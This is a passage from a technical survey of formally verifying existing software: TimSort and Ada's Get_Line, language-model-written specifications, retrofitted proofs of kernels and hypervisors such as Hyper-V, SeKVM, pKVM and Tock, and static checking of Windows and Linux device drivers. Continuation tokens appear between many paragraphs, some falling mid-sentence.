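The team originally aimed to prove that TimSort sorts correctly. After finding the bug, they settled for proving that the repaired version always finishes without an exception. The guarantee in its top-level contract is just `true`, so it doesn't specify the order of the result. The proof still required more than 500 lines of specification, because whether the program crashes depends on how the run lengths change throughout the sort. Proving even an easily stated safety property can require a detailed account of how the program works.

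Specifying and proving all but two of the methods took about three person-months. The team spent much of this time trying out specifications, failing to prove them and correcting them. They later redid these proofs in a new version of KeY in about a week, helped by a new proof technique and by already having the right specifications.

### Get_Line and the manual for `fgets`

Ada programs read lines of text with a library routine called `Get_Line`. AdaCore's *Formal Verification of Legacy Code* (2016) describes a bug that an AdaCore partner reported after the routine had been in use for ten years. The routine raised an error if the last line of a file had a particular length, such as 499 or 500 characters, and did not end with a newline. A developer fixed the bug, and a team then used SPARK, an annotation-based verifier for Ada, to look for others.

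They started with a single precondition, that no code may call the routine at the end of a file. SPARK could not prove that every call met it, because the repair was incomplete and another part of the code needed the same change.

The team then specified the full behavior. `Get_Line` calls the C function `fgets`, so they turned the manual's description of `fgets` into a contract. They added two ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, to hold the file's contents and the current position in it. Two short paragraphs of the manual became a long contract, with separate cases for reaching a newline, reaching the end of the file, and reaching neither.

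Proving `Get_Line` with these contracts exposed two more bugs. One comparison used the wrong length, so the count of characters read was sometimes wrong. The routine also left one of its results unset if the caller supplied an empty string to fill. Both bugs came from a change in 2010, when a developer switched to `fgets` to make the routine faster. The note on that change reads "No change in behavior and good coverage already, so no test case required." An attempt to prove that the old and new versions behaved the same would have failed, revealing the mistake. It would not have revealed the bug found before these two, which dated from 2005.

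The team left the handling of page marks out of the proof. The proof also depends on the contracts for the C functions, which AdaCore tested by writing simple implementations that operate on the ghost variables. These tests can reveal a contract that does not fit the model, but not an error in the model itself. In the contract for `fgetc`, which reads one character, reading a newline leaves the position unchanged, but the real function moves past the newline. This probably matters little when a program reads a single line, but the contract would be wrong for a program that reads a whole file.

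### Bugs in the code and mistakes in the specification

A proof can fail because the code has a bug, because a contract or invariant is wrong or missing, or because the prover is too weak. A counterexample helps to distinguish these causes. When a team tried to verify the original TimSort code with KeY, they were left with an unproved goal in which the invariant held for the last three runs but not necessarily for the fourth from the end. This showed them which check was missing.

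The choice of what to correct can still be open: Python's developers corrected the code, while Java's gave up the invariant.

When a function fails a check, the calling code often helps to decide whether the function has a bug or relies on an unwritten precondition. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, in which a language model proposes contracts and a bounded model checker, usually CBMC, tests them. In their example, a function reads four bytes from a given address without checking that four bytes are available. The model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available, and the system checks whether any caller could cause this. If a caller can, the counterexample may be a real bug, and the system checks it further. If none can, the function relies on an unwritten precondition, and the model adds it to the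 contract.

Adding preconditions can also easily hide bugs, since a counterexample disappears once the contract forbids the input that caused it. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check whether known callers could violate a new precondition. The researchers ran it on VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI. Over 611 rounds of revision, it rejected 95 proposed changes to contracts and produced 43 bug reports, 21 of which the researchers confirmed by reading the code. FM-Agent, a similar system in which a language model also does the checking, produced 120 reports, of which they confirmed 20.

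A clear specification can also make the proof awkward. Wang and colleagues describe a loop that adds up a list from left to right, while the specification defines the sum from the other end. The verifier Dafny cannot prove on its own that the results are equal. Reversing the definition makes the proof easier but the specification harder to read and easier to get wrong, so they recommend keeping the clearer definition and proving that the two agree.

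### Testing a specification

A specification can be too weak even when the code has been proved to satisfy it. In mutation testing, researchers make small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and keep the versions that give wrong results. If one of these faulty versions still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. Zhang and Zhai apply this to postconditions, which state what a function guarantees. They call a set of postconditions complete if the correct code satisfies all of them and every faulty version violates at least one.

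*SpecRL* (2026) applies the same idea to outputs. A language model proposes plausible wrong answers, such as ones that are off by one, and the specification's score is the share of them it rejects.

Artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. A more realistic test is to put known bugs back into the code and see whether the proof fails, as researchers have done with code from the messaging app Signal. The TimSort specification passes this kind of test because the original code, which had a bug, cannot satisfy it.

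A contract can also be trivially true. If its preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so any guarantee holds. To detect this, an engineer can add a statement that is always false and run the checker on it under the same preconditions. If the checker proves the statement, the preconditions are contradictory. BMC-Agent also treats a successful run as inconclusive if the checker had no conditions to check.

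### Specifications written by language models

Language models are good at writing specifications that a verifier accepts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, BMC-Agent produced accepted annotations for 209 of 251 C programs and 112 of 120 Java programs, counting a program as solved if at least one of several attempts worked. Specialised tools did slightly better, with AutoSpec solving 219 of the C programs and SpecGen solving 116 of the Java programs. But acceptance shows only that the code satisfies the annotations, which may omit most of what the code is meant to do.

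Models do much worse when researchers test for completeness. Zhang and Zhai gave five models 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions most often, but for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the models, fewer than half of the sets of postconditions that held for the correct code were also complete, so the usual fault was that a set was true but too weak.

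In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify 164 short programming exercises in Rocq. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with a pass rate of 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.22%.

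These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. When Yang and colleagues had experts write specifications for the same exercises, the best model could still complete the proofs about correct outputs in only 30.49% of cases. Many of the failures therefore came from the proofs rather than the specifications. The models in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

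An incomplete specification can still help find bugs. Sun and colleagues used BMC-Agent's findings to propose 42 fixes for Linux, and the maintainers had merged 14 of them by November 23, 2026. On VibeOS, the whole process cost an estimated 15 cents per function.

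## Proving an existing kernel or hypervisor

PikeOS and Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, were the two commercial systems in Verisoft XT, a German research project that began in 2007. A hypervisor lets one computer run several operating systems at once, each in its own virtual machine. According to *HOL-Boogie* (Wolff, 2009), the whole project, which also covered work on car electronics, cost 24 million euros and took about 100 person-years. Both teams used the verification tool VCC, and Leinenbach and Santen (2009) write in *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* that these two systems drove its development.

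### PikeOS: a contract for every function

PikeOS runs several applications or operating systems side by side on one embedded processor, for instance in aircraft. Its kernel has on the order of 10,000 lines, a tenth as many as Hyper-V. About a tenth of the version used in the verification project was PowerPC assembler. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues explain that they could not change the code to make it easier to verify, because PikeOS was already in wide use. They restricted the task to a single processor but still had to deal with concurrency, because PikeOS is preemptive, meaning that an interrupt can suspend kernel code partway through and let another thread enter the kernel. seL4's designers had mostly avoided this kind of concurrency.

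PikeOS's developers had avoided complicated algorithms to keep the code robust and easy to maintain, so these were not the problem the team had expected. Contracts caused more trouble. VCC checks each function separately and relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls. This keeps each check small, but even a minor helper function needs a contract. The shared data made many of PikeOS's contracts depend on one another, while VCC's error messages concerned only the function being checked.

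Even the wording of a contract matters. Here are two guarantees for a function that computes a whole-number square root of x:

```
result * result <= x   and   (result + 1) * (result + 1) > x

every y from 0 to result has y * y <= x,
and every z greater than result has z * z > x
```

They are logically equivalent, but an automatic prover may be able to verify a calling function with one and not the other.

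To find mistakes earlier, Baumann and colleagues suggest first running a bounded model checker, LLBMC, on the same annotations. LLBMC inlines function calls, so helper functions don't need contracts. If an annotation is false, LLBMC produces a concrete execution that violates it. VCC would still have to provide the full proof.

The PikeOS team started with functions that involved no hardware or concurrency. Next they verified a simple system call through all levels of the kernel, including its assembler, and finally system calls that can be preempted. For parts of the memory manager they wrote five lines of annotation for each line of code. By the end of the project they had verified only some core parts. Baumann and colleagues concluded that specification had replaced proof as the bottleneck. They also concluded that with enough people the method would extend to the rest of PikeOS, but this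 is untested. They report that verifying a whole system takes more effort than verifying each of its functions separately, so the unverified part could have taken more effort per line than the verified part.

### Hyper-V: 100,000 lines and many processors

Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembler. It ran on several processors at once and often shared data between them without locks. *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hyper-V was not written with verification in mind. But it helped that the code formed about 20 layers and that lower layers almost never called higher ones. The team left the program unchanged and added annotations that the ordinary compiler ignored. They hoped that Hyper-V's developers would eventually maintain these annotations along with the code.

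VCC handles concurrency through ownership. A thread may write ordinary data only if it owns that data. Other data may change at any time, but every change must respect a two-state invariant, which relates the values before and after the change. For example, in a simplified version of Hyper-V's table of virtual machines, a two-state invariant forbids any thread from replacing an entry while the virtual machine it points to is still in use. A thread that has found such an entry can therefore rely on it staying there. To use this fact in a proof, an engineer records it in a "claim", and VCC checks that no change permitted to other threads could make the claim false.

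Hyper-V was hard to verify partly because of its optimisations. It had to imitate the processor's cache of address translations for each virtual machine, and the team had to build the first accurate formal model of that cache for x86 processors. Hyper-V's algorithm for imitating the cache contained dozens of intricate optimisations because simple algorithms could slow some workloads by 50% or more. People designing a new hypervisor to be verified could choose a simple algorithm and accept the slowdown, but customers already depended on Hyper-V's speed.

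In late 2008 the team adopted a new verification method and had to start annotating from scratch. By June 2009, 14 engineers were working on the code. In about seven months the team had added 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, or about 20% of the code. VCC needed 25 seconds for an average function, but one proof originally took 50,000 seconds, almost 14 hours. Cohen and colleagues found that engineers became less productive when a check took more than a minute, and that functions needing an hour or more were practically impossible to work on.

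At that pace the other 80% would have taken more than two further years, and the whole project was planned to last three. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) still gives the verified share as 20% and adds that Hyper-V's overall security properties remained unproved. The total effort is uncertain. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 1.5 person-years for Hyper-V and the same for PikeOS, but 14 full-time engineers would do that much work in about six weeks, so Hyper-V probably took much more.

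### μC/OS-II: proving a preemptive kernel

Most methods for verifying concurrent programs assume that the scheduler works. Gotsman and Yang (2011), in *Modular Verification of Preemptive OS Kernels*, point out that this assumption fails in a preemptive kernel, because the scheduler and the code it schedules depend on each other for their correctness. They add that this mutual dependence is even closer in Linux.

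Xu, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *A Practical Verification Framework for Preemptive OS Kernels*, dealt with this problem in μC/OS-II, a commercial real-time kernel with over 6,000 lines of C and 300 of assembler. It runs in medical equipment and on the Mars rover Curiosity. They used Rocq to prove the following kind of refinement:

```
for every application A:
    anything A can be observed to do on the real kernel code,
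    A could also do on the abstract specification
```

For example, the specification of the system call that delays a task has two cases. If the requested delay is zero, the call reports an error. Otherwise it changes the task's status from "ready" to "waiting" and runs the scheduler. Programmers who use this specification never need to know when the kernel switches interrupts on or off.

The proof of the C code must account for interrupts. In Xu and colleagues' approach, a task that disables interrupts gains ownership of data that an interrupt handler might otherwise change, and gives up ownership when it enables them again. This let them reason about the code in between much as they would about sequential code.

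Researchers verified the μC/OS-II kernel's scheduler, timer interrupt handler, time management and four mechanisms by which tasks communicate or wait for each other, including message queues and mutexes. They also proved that the kernel prevents priority inversion, in which a less important task holds up a more important one. They changed the code as little as possible, but they replaced the assembler with abstract operations such as "switch to task x" and did not prove that the real assembler carries these out. In their model, applications can reach kernel data only through system calls. μC/OS-II has no virtual memory to enforce this, so their theorem, unlike seL4's, does not guarantee that the kernel is protected from a malicious application.

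### SeKVM: a small core that protects the whole

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is far too large for any of these methods, with more than two million lines of code when counted together with the Linux kernel. Li and colleagues therefore reorganised it into a version called SeKVM, in which most of the code no longer has to be correct for virtual machines to be secure.

SeKVM splits KVM for Arm processors into two parts. A small core, KCore, handles every switch into and out of a virtual machine and controls access to its memory. KServ contains everything else, including the host's whole Linux kernel, and provides the complicated features. KCore runs at the Arm privilege level intended for hypervisors, while KServ runs one level below and so cannot override KCore's decisions. An attacker who takes over Linux on the host still has to get past KCore to read a virtual machine's data.

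The next step was to prove that KCore's code refines a specification in Rocq. The team divided KCore into 34 layers, as the CertiKOS team had done with its kernel. Page tables caused a problem that the CertiKOS proof had not dealt with. A page table tells the hardware which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Suppose that KCore should give a virtual machine access to physical page p, and that the code does this:

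```
lock the page table
map the address to page p + 1        (wrong: another machine's data)
map the address to page p
unlock the page table
```

Earlier proof methods would accept this code because they treat everything between locking and unlocking as one step, and the final result is correct. But software locks don't restrict the memory hardware. If the virtual machine is also running on a second processor, it can read page p + 1 before the correction. Li and colleagues changed the definition of refinement so that a proof may not merge several updates into one if another processor could see them separately.

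Finally, they used the top-level specification to prove security. Confidentiality means that changing a virtual machine's private data does not change how the other virtual machines or KServ behave. Taken literally, this would forbid a virtual machine from sending even encrypted data through a shared network card. The proof therefore replaces deliberately released data with arbitrary numbers that do not depend on the private data, and shows that no other information leaks. Integrity means that nothing the other virtual machines or KServ do can affect what a virtual machine computes from its own private data. Both theorems hold however KServ behaves, even if it is malicious, so nobody has to verify its millions of lines of code.

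The security proofs also revealed most of the bugs in the new code. The refinement proof had not revealed them because the code correctly implemented an insecure specification.

Splitting KVM took one person-year and the proofs took two. The work produced about 33,000 lines of Rocq for KCore's 3,800 lines, 400 of which are assembler. In most of the team's application tests, SeKVM was less than 10% slower than running without a hypervisor, an overhead similar to ordinary KVM's. Basic operations, such as entering and leaving the hypervisor, took 17% to 28% longer than in KVM.

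SeKVM is a retrofit of KVM, but only about 500 of KCore's 3,800 lines came from KVM. Most of the verified code was therefore new, and the team could write it with the proof in mind. The theorem assumes that the compiler is correct, and it excludes side channels, such as inferring a secret from how long an operation takes. The team did not formally connect the proofs for C, assembler and the cryptographic library. The theorem also covers only confidentiality and integrity, so a compromised KServ could still keep a virtual machine from running.

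### pKVM: testing against a full specification

Google built a similar division into Android. Its hypervisor, pKVM (protected KVM), keeps virtual machines and Android's Linux kernel out of each other's memory and leaves scheduling and devices to Linux. Google's developers wrote its roughly 11,000 lines of code with conventional methods, which took about 30 person-years. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) specified pKVM's functional behavior and automatically checked the code against that specification during tests, but did not prove that the code meets it.

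They wrote the specification in C and compiled it into pKVM. The added code records an abstract version of the data each lock protects, such as a simple list of who can access which page, once when pKVM takes the lock and again when it releases it. For example, when Linux asks to share a page of memory with pKVM, the specification calculates the expected result from the first record. The result should be an error if Linux is not the sole owner of the page, and otherwise a new entry in each of two page tables. The test fails if the expected result differs from the second record.

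The team wrote 41 tests by hand and built a generator for random tests. Completely random requests would quickly crash Linux, so the generator keeps a rough model of who owns which memory and avoids requests that it predicts will cause a crash. It made about 200,000 requests an hour, in runs of up to 24 hours.

Researchers found five bugs in pKVM. In one, a missing check let a malicious Linux kernel overwrite memory with zeros. Running the specification exposed only one of the five, and the researchers found the other four while reading the code closely to write the specification. The random tests were more useful for correcting the specification, in which they revealed nine errors.

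All this took about one person-year, a third of SeKVM's total, and the developers did not have to reorganise their code. But the specification leaves out device access and a few operations that release and retake locks partway through. According to Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, pKVM has also achieved SESIP Level 5, a security certification that no other software system for mass-market consumer electronics had reached. The certificate and the tests are evidence that pKVM works, but they do not prove that it works in every execution.

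### Tock: a redesign prompted by the proof

Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers, written in Rust. Google uses it in security chips and Microsoft in its Pluton 2 security processor. Rust's type system prevents many memory errors inside the kernel, but applications can be in any language, so the kernel needs hardware to keep them apart. Small processors have no virtual memory, so Tock uses their memory protection unit, which checks each access against a short list of regions that the kernel sets up for the running application.

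In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that an application can access only its own memory. They used Flux, an annotation-based verifier for Rust, and found seven bugs, six of which broke this isolation. One was in the function that allocates an application's memory. The hardware accepts only regions of certain sizes and positions, so the region it enforced could be larger than the kernel intended and could overlap the kernel's own data. Another was in the kernel's assembly code, which started an application without first taking the processor out of privileged mode, so the application could ignore the memory protection.

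The original design made such mistakes likely because one function both decided on the memory layout and dealt with the hardware's restrictions. Checking that function also took over 90% of the time Flux spent on the original code. The team split the two tasks and made the kernel track the regions that the hardware actually enforces. Checking the redesigned code took 36 seconds instead of more than five minutes. The new version, TickTock, allocates kernel memory for an application in half the time, and switching between an application and the kernel takes only 0.3% longer.

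The annotations total 3,600 lines for 22,000 lines of Rust. Rindisbacher and colleagues note that proofs about kernels in proof assistants are often 10 to 100 times as long as the kernel. Part of this difference is because isolation requires much less proof than functional correctness. Flux also assumes the contracts of 125 of the 2,581 functions without checking them, though the team proved some of the necessary facts separately in Lean. The proof about interrupts covers only one family of Arm processors and not the RISC-V chips.

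In a second retrofit, Samir Rashid used Verus to verify the virtual alarms, or timers, that Tock applications rely on. The programme for the TockWorld 8 conference lists a talk by Rashid on this work.

### ASTERIOS: a proof without the source code

In *No Crash, No Exploit* (2020), Nicole, Lemerre and colleagues verified ASTERIOS, a commercial real-time kernel made by Krono-Safe, without changing it or seeing its source code. The kernel has about 10,000 machine instructions and ran on four Arm processor cores in their study. They used abstract interpretation to prove that the kernel never crashes and that no application can gain the kernel's privileges.

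The proof of the second property needs no specification of what applications may do, because the analysis lets an application execute any sequence of instructions that the hardware permits at that moment. If an application could ever run with full privileges, it could put the machine into any state, and the analysis could not rule any out. So if the analysis rules out even one state, no application can gain full privileges.

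The analysis found a real vulnerability in a preliminary version. The kernel rejected system calls with numbers above 7, but its table had only six entries, so call number 6 made it jump to an unintended address. In some configurations an attacker could control the contents of that address. On a later version with the fault fixed, the analysis completed the proof in under eight minutes. The researchers had written 58 lines of annotations by hand and extracted another 1,057 automatically from a sample application.

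The method relies on features common in embedded kernels, especially a mostly fixed memory layout. Nicole and colleagues say it would work poorly on kernels that use a general-purpose memory allocator after start-up, or on complex code that shares data without locks, such as Hyper-V's. The method also does not show that a system call does what its manual describes.

### Why some attempts got further than others

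| System | Code examined | Result | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PikeOS | about 10,000 lines | functional correctness of some core parts | none |
| Hyper-V | 105,000 lines | about 20% of the code verified | none apart from annotations |
| μC/OS-II | over 6,300 lines | functional correctness of key modules | very few |
| SeKVM | 3,800-line core of a system with over 2 million lines | confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | split in two, core mostly new |
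| pKVM | about 11,000 lines | tests against a specification | checking code added for tests |
| Tock | 22,000 lines, including models for the proof | isolation of applications | memory protection redesigned |
| ASTERIOS | about 10,000 instructions | no crashes, no privilege escalation | none |

No team proved the full functional correctness of an entire existing kernel without changing it. The SeKVM and Tock teams completed their main proofs after rewriting the code that security depended on. The ASTERIOS team changed nothing, but proved properties that do not depend on what the kernel is for. Freedom to change the code therefore seems to matter a great deal when the goal is more ambitious than proving such properties. Seven cases are not enough to confirm this, because the systems differ in size and the tools improved between 2009 and 2025. The Hyper-V proof, for example, would have been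 hard to finish under any conditions.

Shared state makes a specification harder to write and maintain, even when it is used only for testing. Memarian and colleagues had to organise theirs around pKVM's locks, because the test code can meaningfully record data only while pKVM holds the lock that protects it. When Google's developers later gave each virtual processor its own lock to improve speed, the researchers had to divide the abstract state in the same way, even though most of the requests pKVM accepts had not changed.

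Assembler is a small part of every kernel here, but leaving it out of the verification can miss serious bugs. Tock's missing change of processor mode and the faulty check in ASTERIOS were both in handwritten assembler, and both could give an application control of the machine. Nicole and colleagues covered such code automatically because they analysed the compiled program. The Tock team had to model the processor's instructions and describe the interrupt handlers in terms of that model, so their proof holds only if those descriptions match the real assembler.

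The more a specification depends on what the developers intended, the more the verification team needs their help. Baumann and colleagues, one of whom worked for PikeOS's maker, say that information from the system's architects and developers is vital for finding the right abstractions. Google's developers could read and correct the pKVM specification because it was in C. Nicole and colleagues needed little more than a general presentation of ASTERIOS and a sample application.

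The owners' cooperation also matters after a proof is finished, because the code keeps changing. The Cambridge researchers have maintained their pKVM specification across several Android versions. TickTock is a separate version of Tock, so Tock's existing users benefit from its proof only if they switch to TickTock or Tock's maintainers adopt the redesign.

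## Checking existing device drivers

A device driver lets an operating system use hardware such as a printer port or a network card. Windows and Linux run many drivers inside the kernel, with all of its privileges, although hardware makers and other outside developers write a lot of them. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova et al., 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85% of Windows XP crashes.

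The PikeOS team wrote a contract for every function it verified. Nobody could do that for thousands of drivers, so Microsoft's researchers wrote rules about how any driver may use the kernel instead of specifying what each driver should do. For example, a driver must never acquire a lock twice without releasing it in between. Checking such a rule doesn't show that a printer driver can print, but experts have to write the rule only once and can then check it on every driver that uses the same kernel functions. Microsoft combined these rules with an analysis engine called SLAM to make Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which it shipped to driver developers.

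### SLAM on a short driver fragment

This fragment is a shortened version of an example by Ball and colleagues. A driver handles waiting requests one at a time and uses a lock to protect the queue:

```
do {
    acquire(lock);
    old = count;
    request = take_next();
    if (request) {
        release(lock);
        finish(request);
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != old);
release(lock);
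```

The code obeys the locking rule, but only because the driver changes `count` exactly when it releases the lock inside the loop. If there is a request, the driver does both and repeats the loop. If there is none, it leaves the loop still holding the lock and releases it on the last line.

SLAM first replaces the fragment with a program that tracks a single true-or-false fact, whether the driver holds the lock. Every condition that doesn't concern this fact becomes a free choice, written here as a question mark:

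```
do {
    if (locked) error();    locked = true;
    if (?) {
        if (!locked) error();    locked = false;
    }
} while (?);
if (!locked) error();    locked = false;
```

This program can do everything the original can do with the lock, and more. It has so few states that SLAM can search all of them. The search finds a violation, in which the program acquires the lock, skips the `if`, goes round the loop and acquires the lock again.

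SLAM then follows the same path through the original code to see whether any input could cause it. On this path the driver sets `old` to `count` and never changes `count`, so the two are equal at the end of the loop. But going round again requires them to differ. The violation is therefore impossible, and the contradiction shows which fact was missing. SLAM adds it, here under the name `changed`, meaning that `count` differs from `old`:

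```
do {
    if (locked) error();    locked = true;
    changed = false;
    if (?) {
        if (!locked) error();    locked = false;
        changed = true;
    }
} while (changed);
if (!locked) error();    locked = false;
```

This time the search finds no way to reach `error()`. Since the simplified program can do everything the original can, the original obeys the rule too. If the path had been possible in the original code, SLAM would have reported it to the developer as a bug.

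The method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, needs no contracts or invariants from the developer. It may never finish, because SLAM can keep finding false violations and adding facts. In practice, though, a few facts were usually enough. In the 2006 tests, half of the checks that reached an answer needed at most two rounds of refinement, and SLAM tracked about eight facts at each point in a driver.

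One bug it found was in the 24,536-line Windows driver for the parallel port. When a driver has dealt with a request, it hands the request back to the kernel, which may then reuse the request's memory. If someone pulled a laptop out of its docking station while the driver was closing the port, the driver handed the same request back twice. Testers would rarely produce that situation, and the bug had survived code reviews and extensive testing.

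### Modelling the rest of the operating system

A driver has no main program. The kernel calls its functions, and it calls the kernel's. SDV's environment model therefore has two parts: a harness that calls the driver, and stubs that replace the kernel functions the driver uses. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, in *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform*, illustrate this with a sample driver that contains a bug. In simplified form:

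```
read(request):                                      the driver
    acquire(lock)
    status = copy(request.buffer, driver.buffer, 512)
    if status == FAILURE:  return FAILURE
    release(lock)
    return SUCCESS

copy(destination, source, length):                  a stub
    return SUCCESS or FAILURE

main:                                               the harness
    call read or write
```

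If copying fails, the driver returns without releasing the lock. SDV finds this bug because the stub can return success or failure on any call. The stub never copies anything, but this doesn't affect the check because the rule concerns only the lock.

Such a model deliberately lets kernel functions fail at any moment. This helps find bugs in error handling, but it can also produce situations that never occur on a real computer. For example, if two kernel functions always succeed or fail together, two independent stubs would still allow one to succeed and the other to fail, and SDV might report a bug that could never happen.

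The order of calls causes a similar problem. SDV's simpler harness calls one driver function at a time, with any input and from any starting state. Passing this check gives a strong guarantee, but many correct drivers fail because they rely on an earlier call having set something up. The other harness loads the driver, starts the device, calls one function, removes the device and unloads the driver. It gives fewer false alarms, but checking takes longer. Trying every possible order of calls would have required too much computation.

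Microsoft spent more than three years on the first 60 or so rules. Those for power management and plugging in devices were especially hard, and kernel experts often disagreed about the details. Ball and colleagues traced nearly all false alarms to the rules or the environment model and few to SLAM itself. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* quotes a senior manager as saying, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." But after the team wrote guidelines, software engineers and interns without experience in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the 210 rules in the 2009 version.

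### Results on Windows drivers

In 2006 Ball and colleagues described running SDV on 126 drivers that had been in use for years and averaged 12,000 lines each. SDV reported 206 violations. The team investigated 65 of them and found that 53 were real bugs and 12 were false alarms.

They gave more detail for 26 sample drivers that Microsoft published for other developers to learn from. Of 1,664 checks, each testing one driver against one rule, 1,546 passed. But 885 of these passed trivially, because the driver never did anything that could break the rule. Another 64 checks ran out of time after 33 minutes.

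A new version of the engine did much better. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues ran 5,727 checks on 69 drivers (*SLAM2*, 2010). Only 2 of the 512 reported violations were false alarms, and 187 checks gave no useful answer. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is probably too optimistic, because some of the drivers had deliberately inserted bugs. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives a rate of 10% for the same type of driver.

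During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft required its own drivers to pass SDV. Developers ran it after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed all of them. The company had no reliable figures for drivers from other vendors.

Microsoft also wrote rules for a new driver interface while still designing it. If a rule was hard to express, the designers tried to change the interface. In the 2010 tests, only 2 of 5,202 checks on drivers for the new interface gave no result, and there were no false alarms. This suggests that designing just the interface for verification can make drivers much easier to check. But the new interface also made drivers much smaller, which would have made them easier to check anyway.

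### Linux and its changing interfaces

The Linux Driver Verification project at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow applies a similar method to Linux. *Klever* (Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov, 2023) describes the project's current framework. Klever splits the kernel into modules, most of them drivers, generates an environment model for each and passes the result to the model checker CPAchecker.

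They checked 2,059 modules from Linux 5.5 against 17 sets of rules about kernel functions. Unlike SDV, Klever also checked memory safety, which covers faults such as reading outside an array:

| Result on Linux 5.5 | Memory safety | Rules about kernel functions |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, under the model's assumptions | 910 (44%) | 29,033 (83%) |
| No answer | 869 (42%) | 5,885 (17%) |
| Warnings | 280 (14%) | 85 (0.2%) |
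| Real faults among the warnings | 34 | 30 |

Most warnings were false alarms, and only about one in eight memory-safety warnings was real. However, the 64 real faults were hard to find by other methods, since 41 were in error-handling code that rarely runs and 52 required a complicated interaction with the kernel. Over the years, Linux developers have acknowledged more than 400 faults that Klever helped to find.

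The environment models for Linux take up more than 21,000 lines, about four times as many as the rules. They still don't cover every way the kernel calls a driver, so the analysis reached only 38% of the lines in the chosen modules. Extending the models gets steadily harder, because the 100 most common types account for about 80% of driver functions and the rest belong to many rare types.

Linux also changes quickly. Developers added 2.6 million lines in the year before version 5.7.7, and the functions that drivers call can change from one version to the next. Zakharov and colleagues ran Klever without adjustments on a version released 14 months after Linux 5.5. The share of checks that gave a proof fell only slightly. But in the checks of kernel functions, false alarms caused by inaccurate environment models rose from 20 to 42, mainly because drivers had begun to use functions that nobody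 had modelled. An environment model therefore needs regular maintenance, even if the rules stay the same.

### What a pass guarantees

When SDV passes a driver, it has analyzed every path through the driver that the harness can start. The guarantee covers only the rule being checked, and a driver that obeys every rule could still write the wrong data to a disk. SDV also can't show that a driver eventually finishes each request.

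Even for that one rule, the result depends on several assumptions. SDV assumes that the driver never writes through a stray pointer. It checks one thread at a time, so it misses bugs that appear only when two threads interfere. The 2006 version also treated numbers as having no upper limit, so it could miss overflow bugs like the one Bentley missed in his proof of binary search.

The engine can be wrong too. In 2010 Ball and colleagues found strong evidence that the first version of SLAM had passed some drivers without proving them correct, because it had wrongly ruled out some executions. Another Microsoft engine, Yogi, reported no bugs in eight checks where the new version of SLAM found real ones. Neither engine produced a proof that a separate program could check, whereas Isabelle checks the proof of seL4.

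A pass from Klever is also weaker because it doesn't cover code that the environment model never reaches, which was most of the code in these tests. For most rules, Klever models concurrent events as a sequence, so it doesn't check some possible executions. These results are better evidence that the tools find bugs than that the remaining drivers have none.

### The retirement of Static Driver Verifier

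Microsoft no longer supports SDV. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the driver kit for Windows 11 version 24H2 omits it, so developers who still want it must download an older kit. The replacement is CodeQL, which searches code for patterns written as queries. Microsoft's *Code Analysis for Drivers* states that the company's hardware certification programme now requires CodeQL, but the *SDV Deprecation Announcement* still lists SDV results as part of certification for some older server versions of Windows.

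Microsoft has replaced a tool that tried to prove drivers correct, within the limits above, with CodeQL. CodeQL can find violations of many of the same rules, but it doesn't try to prove that a driver has none.

### Writing drivers anew

The opposite approach is to create new drivers together with evidence that they are correct. Termite, which Leonid Ryzhyk and colleagues presented in 2009, generated a driver's code from formal specifications of the device and of the operating system's interface. People had to write the specifications instead of the driver, and a mistake in them could end up in the generated code.

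*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* describes a driver that a person wrote and verified. Pancake is a small language between C and assembler, with no undefined behaviour, no threads and no way to allocate memory while a program runs. The team cites earlier research showing that 19% of Linux driver bugs involved concurrency, and a single-threaded driver avoids these. Their operating system, LionsOS, runs drivers as separate programs on top of seL4, so each can be simple.

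The team chose a driver for a common Ethernet controller. The one member with no experience in verification translated it from C to Pancake, then verified it in about three person-months with Viper, an annotation-based tool. The proof shows, among other things, that the driver writes only permitted values to the device, follows LionsOS's rules for signalling, and passes on the address and length of every packet. SDV's general rules would not cover the last property, which is specific to this driver's job. The Pancake driver handled as much traffic as the C version but used about 10% more processor time.

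The proof required 1,247 lines of annotations and models for 411 lines of code. More than half of the 1,247 lines describe the device and the neighbouring parts of LionsOS, so environment models took much of the work here too. The team hasn't proved that its translation from Pancake to Viper is correct. The compiler's main theorem covers programs that start at a single function, but LionsOS calls this driver through several.

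Verifying the 2,059 Linux modules this way would take more than 500 person-years, at three person-months each. The team expects later drivers to be quicker, once there are examples to copy. But Linux modules average 1,300 lines, compared with 351 for the original C driver, and few of them were written for a system as simple as LionsOS.

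## Ruling out run-time errors in embedded and library code

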